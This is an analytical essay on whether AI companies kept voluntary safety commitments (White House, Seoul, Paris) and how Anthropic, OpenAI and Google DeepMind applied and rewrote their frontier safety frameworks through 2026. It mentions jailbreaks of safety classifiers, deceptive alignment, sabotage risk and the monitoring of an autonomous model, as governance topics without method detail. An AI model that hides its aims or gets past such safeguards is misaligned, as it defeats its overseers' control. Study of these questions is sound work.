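The history of medical research therefore supports Mittelstadt's conclusion that principles are not enough, but it suggests that he gives too much credit to shared aims and tradition. If so, AI's lack of a professional tradition matters less than it seems to, and its lack of accountability matters more. Tradition may have helped later, once review boards existed, because doctors already accepted that they owed something to their patients. That could explain why nearly all the investigators in the 1970s survey agreed that review protected subjects, but it does not explain how researchers behaved in the twenty years before the boards existed.

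Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, but he also wanted AI ethics to address organisations and their business models, not just individual wrongdoers. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes up his argument and asks who could be held to standards, given that AI has no regulated profession. This is easier to answer for the most capable models than it was for AI in general, because a regulator can impose standards on the companies that build them, much as NIH dealt with universities and left them to control their own researchers.

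### Few companies, public promises and no list of subjects

The outlook for AI codes is better than it was for medical codes in one respect, because only a few companies develop the most capable models, whereas hundreds of American institutions did research on people. In this way frontier AI is closer to recombinant DNA in 1974 than to hospital medicine. Outsiders can watch a few companies closely, and the companies can watch one another. King and Lenox also draw on a theory that voluntary cooperation is easier in small groups, because one or two members may value the result enough to contribute more than their share. Competition for customers makes the outlook for AI codes worse, however, and the biologists of 1974 did not face it while they paused their experiments.

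AI companies also publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can read them, including employees and critics, whereas the Pentagon kept its version of the Nuremberg Code secret. The frameworks are more specific than the principles Mittelstadt criticised, which makes it possible to catch a company breaking its word.

But outsiders also need independent evidence of what a company did to check whether it kept a published promise. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care's public codes only because a separate law made factories report their emissions. Journal editors could enforce registration because they could look up a trial themselves. If a company is the only source of information about its safety tests, readers can compare its policy only with its own account of what it did.

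The largest difference between medical research and AI is in who gets hurt. A medical experiment has subjects whose names a hospital can list. If criminals use an AI model to attack a water system, the people who lose their water never took part in an experiment, so a subject's consent and right to withdraw have no obvious equivalent. An injured person may also find it hard to show which model or which company's decision caused the harm. Mittelstadt adds that developers may never learn how their choices affected people, and that professionals behave worse when they are far from their potential victims.

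On the other hand, a dangerous AI model also puts people with influence at risk. Few such people could imagine themselves in the place of the men at Tuskegee, a small, powerless group whom everyone else could overlook. But a legislator who reads about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon can imagine being among the victims, and so can the people who built the model.

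## What AI companies promised governments, and what they did, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have made two main sets of safety promises to governments. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight commitments to the White House. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including nine that signed the White House commitments, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. No law required any company to sign, and neither set carries a penalty for breaking it. But the Seoul commitments had a deadline, so outsiders could see which companies missed it.

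### Eight commitments to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments, in July 2023. That September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group, which included IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. Apple joined in July 2024.

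The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its most specific promise is to publish a report with every significant new model, covering the safety tests the company ran, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The companies also promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. The text lists the dangers to look for, such as help with biological weapons. They promised to limit access to the weights of unreleased models to staff whose jobs required it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

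Other promises are too vague to check. The companies committed to "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", and almost any large technology company could cite something it had done toward either goal.

The July commitments that mention particular models also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that released a slightly weaker model did not have to publish a report on it. The September version fixed much of this problem by comparing each new model with the same company's most advanced one.

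The commitments had no deadline. They took effect immediately, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. No one was assigned to check whether they did. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The White House itself called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

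### Scoring the sixteen companies

The White House had not arranged for anyone to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase required, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and anything published after 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

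Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time, so this is respectable but not high. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. If two people who studied the text closely disagree on a quarter of cases, a company can easily find a reading that suits it.

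OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, then Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13 percent. On average, companies had published evidence that they were keeping about half of their promises (52 percent according to the paper's summary, 53 percent according to its detailed results).

The averages for each commitment varied much more:

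| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including bias and privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Share safety information with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models, inside and outside the company | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
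| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 23% |

For the security of model weights, the paper's summary gives an average score of 17 percent, with eleven of the sixteen companies at zero, while its detailed tables give 23 percent, with ten at zero. The tables give Palantir full marks by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Giving it zero instead produces the summary's figures. The lower average is the better guide to what companies had disclosed, since Palantir had disclosed nothing on the subject.

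### One indicator: insider threats

The White House text commits companies to "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for noticing employees who might steal or leak a model. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran one for its own models or AI services.

Anthropic was the only one of the sixteen companies to earn the point on evidence, because its safety framework indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Palantir got the point by default. OpenAI got zero because the researchers found no evidence of such a programme. Google got zero because nothing it had published clearly tied insider threat detection to its Gemini models. IBM and Salesforce also got zero. Both sold security services of this kind to customers, but neither had clearly stated that it used them to protect its own models.

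Google has guarded valuable code for decades and presumably has some way of detecting theft by its staff, so its score of zero probably reflects what it chose to publish. Anthropic's point may overstate its safeguards, because it rests on the company's own description of its programme. The commitment calls for a "robust" programme, and nobody outside Anthropic had tested whether this one would catch anyone.

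### Missing evidence and easy points

The same two errors affect the whole scorecard. A company can keep a promise and still score zero, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Security is the clearest case, since a detailed account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three security indicators.

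Some zeros also came from strict readings. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee but lost the point for empowering its "trust and safety" team because the researchers found no mention of a team by that name. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft missed it despite their joint $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

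Companies also got points they had done little to earn. The average of 92 percent for labelling AI-made content is inflated because companies whose models made no audio or images received full marks. The eight whose models did averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment. All sixteen got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, although it was unclear whether members shared any sensitive information there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

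The study therefore measures how well companies documented their promises, which is related to, but different from, how well they kept them. It is most reliable for public reporting, because there the companies had promised to publish. Only five of the sixteen companies earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, and five earned it for reporting the results of adversarial testing. A need for secrecy doesn't excuse those failures, although the commitments allowed companies to withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish.

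### Would they have done it anyway?

Even a perfect score would not prove that a company had changed its behaviour because of the pledge. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell them. The researchers also searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI earned credit for a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, that it had launched in April 2023.

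King and Lenox could compare companies that joined the chemical industry's code with companies that didn't, before and after it began, but Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the AI commitments, and only once. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for those that signed in September. Both groups had had more than fifteen months to act, so the earlier signing date probably doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports this explanation. It signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored 37 percent, and it was the only small start-up in the first group that didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association.

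The pledge most plausibly had an effect where companies did things they had not done before. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they promised to create or join a body for sharing safety information. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. They were the only two companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government. The pledge may have contributed to both changes, but the institute was also asking for access, and the companies had their own reasons to want an industry body.

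Wang and colleagues note that President Biden's order on AI was later rescinded but that nobody undid the companies' commitments. However, the administration that had promised to remind companies of their responsibilities was no longer in office.

### Seoul and the February 2025 deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the signatories had also signed at the White House. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

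Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also specifies much of a framework's content. A company has to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It must say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model.

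That last promise goes further than anything in the White House commitments. But each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. It must also explain how outsiders are involved in assessing its risks, "if at all", so it can meet that requirement by saying that they are not. A company that breaks these commitments faces no penalty except bad publicity.

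*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows which companies had published a framework by March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline. Ten of the original sixteen had: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without setting out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

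MLex (2025) reported that four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, just before the summit. METR listed frameworks from two of them, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic, but none from the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. That brought the total to twelve frameworks from twenty signatories.

xAI's framework was only a draft. The company undertook to publish a revised version within three months, missed its own date in May 2025 and released one that August.

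In a press release published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. METR's list gives a more favorable picture because it covers which documents existed, while Midas also judged whether they contained what the companies had promised.

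Ten of the sixteen companies published frameworks, which is still better evidence that a voluntary promise can work than the White House scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, Google by only a few days. The other seven did so afterwards, most of them in February 2025 as the deadline arrived. There was a similar rush to register drug trials when medical journals set a deadline, but the editors could refuse to publish a researcher's work, and the governments at Seoul had no comparable power. A public promise with a date and a short list of signatories seems to have been enough to get most of these companies to publish a document.

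Writing a framework takes little effort, though, and the companies with the most to lose from bad publicity in Europe and America were also the most likely to publish one. Whether a company published a framework by the deadline does not show whether it would follow it when that meant delaying a product.

### Disputed promises

AI companies accused of breaking a promise usually reply that they kept it, and the wording of the promise often supports either claim.

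Meta said that publishing material on its models' abilities and limitations fulfilled its White House commitment to share information. Wang and colleagues credited that material under public reporting, and counted as information sharing only what a company passed on without making it public. They still gave Meta a point for sharing information with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, but none for sharing it with the government. Salesforce said it rewarded outsiders who found flaws, and it did have a bug bounty programme. The researchers gave it no points because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems, which it could have done in one sentence on its website.

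A more consequential dispute arose after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report in March 2025. Google published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller report after that. It said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

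Google could argue from the wording of its commitments that it had not broken them. The White House commitments require a report for "all new significant model public releases" but set no date, and neither did the companies' promise at Seoul to report publicly on their models' abilities and limitations. But the public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a report is most useful when people first have access to a model. If calling a release experimental postpones the duty to report, a company can decide for itself when the duty begins. Doctors had used a similar freedom when they described an experiment as treatment.

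OpenAI made its best-known disputed promise to the public rather than to a government. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, at first agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That August he wrote that the company remained committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety work across the company.

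This was different from the original pledge, though Altman presented them as the same. The 2023 promise covered a particular research problem, while "safety work" can include almost anything a company does to make a product behave well, much of which it would have to do anyway to sell the product. Still, the four years had not run out, so critics could not prove that OpenAI had missed the target. Outsiders can't check either version without figures on how OpenAI divides its computing power, which only the company can measure.

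In each of these disputes the company was also the main source of the evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies regularly publish a standard report on what they have done about each commitment. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists all its commitments and what it has done about each. Critics can use the page to see which claims to examine, though it does not prove that Anthropic has kept its commitments.

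Another scorecard, the AI Safety Index, also gives companies credit for work they have not published. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, sends companies a questionnaire and asks a panel of experts to grade them. The experts depend on the companies' own answers for evidence of unpublished work. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The index grades safety practices in general, including some that companies had never promised, so a low grade does not show that a company broke a promise.

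### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed another declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

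According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), Canada's list had six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups. Unlike the Dutch list, it included Sakana AI but not Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom. The Canadian government said the declaration was open to new signatories and the list would change, which may explain the extra countries on the Dutch list but not Sakana's absence from it.

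Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Amazon and xAI are also missing from both lists. Only five of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul appear on either list, including Mistral, which had missed the Seoul deadline for a framework.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, a promise most of the large ones had already made twice. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets no outsider test its models could argue that its existing practice satisfies this. The developers only "recognize" or "acknowledge" some other problems, such as the removal of safeguards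 from models that anyone can download. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

One of its promises is clearer than the Seoul equivalent. Developers commit to having a way to shut down any model within their control, including during training and while only their own staff are using it. An inspector could check this by asking a company to demonstrate the mechanism. The Seoul text required companies to stop if risks became intolerable, but let them decide when that was.

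The Paris signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. The White House and Seoul commitments left companies to oversee themselves. The new promise could be much stronger, but how much it requires of a company depends on whether its national authorities have set any standards. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the best-known signatories, are based in the United States, whose government did not sign.

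## How AI companies applied and rewrote their safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These three companies have had more time than the other Seoul signatories to apply and rewrite their frameworks. Together they had published at least fifteen versions by December 2026.

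### How a framework works

A company first names an ability that could make its models very dangerous. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which it requires stronger safeguards, and tests whether new models reach it. If one does, the company applies the safeguards or, if they are not ready, holds the model back.

The simplest example is chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models Anthropic promises classifiers (AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous answers). It also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards), limits which customers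 can be exempt from the classifiers, and protects the model's weights against theft. Anthropic calls these measures AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because a stolen or misbehaving model can do harm before it is released.

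Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called critical capability levels. The company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing one. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels, at which it starts assessing and reducing a risk before the model reaches a critical one.

Some thresholds are much harder to test than others. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that the company makes two normal years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. Anthropic must also find it plausible that AI caused much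 of the speed-up, rather than extra staff or chips. Nobody can observe how fast the same research would have gone without AI, so the assessment depends heavily on judgment.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rival models already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve it first.

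This is a form of prior approval, but the people who give it are part of the company's own governance. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, an internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a written case that a model is safe enough before the company releases it broadly.

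None of the three policies gives an outsider the power to stop a release or impose a penalty. Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The company promises to investigate, correct the problem and protect the employee from retaliation. It must tell the board about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public. About once a year it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

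Anthropic has published some of its own breaches. In October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy in the first year, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Among them, it had finished one round of the tests required every three months three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. The company judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

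Anthropic volunteered this information, and outsiders would probably never have noticed a three-day delay. But the new version of the policy, published with the list, eliminated two of the rules that Anthropic had broken by extending the testing interval to six months and dropping the fixed margin.

### Decisions that cost something

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not used before. It had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force therefore required the new safeguards, because a model could keep the ordinary ones only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

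The safeguards used computing power and engineers' time, and the classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists. Anthropic had published plans for the safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, which suggests that the threshold gave its staff a reason to prepare. A company that feared being linked to a biological attack might have built something similar without a framework. Even so, Anthropic took an expensive step when its own written rule required it. That is close to evidence that the rule changed its conduct, and such evidence is rare for medical codes.

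The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 probably cost Anthropic more, since it kept one of its best models off general sale. Anthropic said it restricted the model because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access to help them secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found a real improvement in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, so the restriction was probably not just for publicity.

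But this was not required by Anthropic's framework, whose thresholds covered weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid blame for a wave of break-ins, or to build goodwill with governments and large customers. Whatever the reasons, customers should not assume that Anthropic would have to do the same again.

OpenAI acted on its threshold for cyberattacks in August 2026, after tests over a few days showed large advances in Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced the finding the next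 day. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model acted on its own, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security rules.

OpenAI gave its framework as the reason, and work stopped as a result. It is less clear that the company did everything the framework required. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, although it could fairly reply that it had not found Astra to be at the Critical level. It did not report how much work it had paused or for how long. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. It evidently expected questions about security, because it assured readers of the announcement that Astra had not been involved in exploiting Hugging Face, a site where developers share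 AI models.

In November 2026 Anthropic made a more obvious sacrifice when it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

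The framework apparently did not require the delay. It requires Anthropic to wait only if the company has a clear lead or if all its closest competitors have strong safety measures, and Amodei's description of the race makes a clear lead seem unlikely. The delay also went further than Anthropic's prospectus had suggested. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down on its own.

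Outsiders cannot check the original training schedule, so they have to take Amodei's word for the length of the delay. Anthropic had listed on the stock market less than two weeks before and was campaigning for a law to slow the whole industry, which gave it reasons both to avoid a delay and to publicise one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that means giving something up and sometimes does not, which fits the decisions described here.

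The record is clearer for a smaller goal that Anthropic set in February 2026, which was to find jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic graded the result itself, but it had fixed the comparison and the date in advance.

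### What the revisions changed

| Version | Change in wording | Had the old wording come into play? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Doubled the testing interval and dropped the fixed safety margin; made an AI's ability to copy itself and survive independently a trigger for more tests, no longer for stronger safeguards | Yes: Anthropic had just missed the interval and the margin |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Nearly: the first release under ASL-3 came seven weeks later |
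| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop | Nearly: the same release came eight days later |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the pledge to pause | No, but two weeks earlier Anthropic had reported growing difficulty in ruling out a research threshold |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified what doubling the pace of progress means; confirmed that it may pause when the policy does not require it | No known case |
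| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | New power |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | No known case |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the research threshold; let fewer employees see full risk reports; required disclosure of redactions | Possibly close, for the research threshold |
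| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Removed persuasion; allowed weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | No known case |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Added deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its aims | New risk |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation and sharpened its thresholds | New risk |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Added earlier warning levels and raised security against misuse | New requirement |

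The revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. Google DeepMind's mostly tightened its framework. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research as the areas covered in 2024. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* adds deceptive alignment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, describes a higher security standard that takes account of insiders and well-funded criminal groups. But the public record has no case of Google holding back a model under its framework that is as clear as OpenAI's with Astra.

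On 14 May 2025, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk.

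That is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but the timing still looks bad. Anthropic released Opus 4 eight days after the revision, and the old wording would have required it to protect the model against a skilled employee by then. It might have been able to do so. If not, it would have had to delay a major product or break its word, and the revision removed that problem.

OpenAI's main revision of its framework removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked. The first version had barred the release of any model still rated High for persuasion after safeguards. The Critical level meant content strong enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" against their natural interests, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm. According to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework*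 (2025), the company would instead address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. Mowshowitz accepted that society had to provide much of the answer but thought this did not excuse OpenAI from testing for persuasion.

OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion in 2024, one level below the threshold in its persuasion rule, so the rule had not blocked anything when the company dropped it. Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later, evidently believing that a company could still set a threshold for this kind of danger.

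The same revision let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another company released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) links the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI added the clause about two months before reporting that its models were approaching the High level for biology, and it has not announced using it.

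These conditions make the clause narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. But OpenAI decides whether they are met, and the last one is weak protection if the rival has almost no safeguards, because a company can be more careful than such a rival and still release something dangerous.

### The pledge to pause

The largest change was to Anthropic's central promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In October 2024 the company still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

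On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced it with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match them. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then be at least as careful as they are. In either situation, Anthropic is unlikely to fall behind by waiting. The old pledge was not limited to these situations and would have applied even if a careless competitor were about to overtake Anthropic.

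Anthropic had never announced a pause under the old pledge before removing it. But on 10 February, when the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating research work, it warned that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If a model crossed that threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned AI. Anthropic went further than this rule required by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

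Anthropic narrowed its threshold for dramatic acceleration in a revision that took effect on 8 July. Under the new wording, the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic reasoned that it wanted to detect the start of a process in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement, and that steady progress might continue at the same pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

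Four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, even under the narrower wording. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. In the first, from October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, dated 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred. In the third, dated 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report on that model's tests and safeguards, it had stated that the model itself did not appear to meet the threshold.

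Under the current policy, the declaration means that Anthropic plans to log and monitor all its critical AI development, run ambitious security projects and examine its models for dangerous tendencies. It must also get an outside review if it significantly redacts a risk report on models past the threshold. The recommendations for the industry are much harder to meet. They include security that even well-staffed attackers could not reliably defeat, and protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

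It is uncertain whether the old pledge would have forced a pause in November. The 2025 version had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it applied to what a model could do, while Anthropic based its declaration on models it had not yet built. The old wording might have become binding only with the next model, whose training Anthropic then chose to delay. Anthropic's conduct is more impressive because the delay was voluntary, but the company can end the delay whenever it decides it is ready.

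### Can a company bind itself?

The companies have two main reasons for revising their frameworks. The first is that the early thresholds were partly guesses, because nobody had run such a policy before 2023. Some rules turned out to measure the wrong thing. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that an AI did not need ASL-3 safeguards just because it could copy itself and survive independently at the level the company had first specified. Anthropic also found that testing every three months led its staff to run rushed tests instead of thorough ones.

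This is a good reason for some revisions. Jay Katz had warned that people learn to neglect a code they cannot follow to the letter, and a company that kept a threshold it considered meaningless would encourage the same neglect. The argument is weaker when the revision comes just before the rule would constrain the company. By then the company knows what the old wording would require of it, and outsiders can't tell whether it changed the rule because it had learned more about the danger or only to avoid those requirements.

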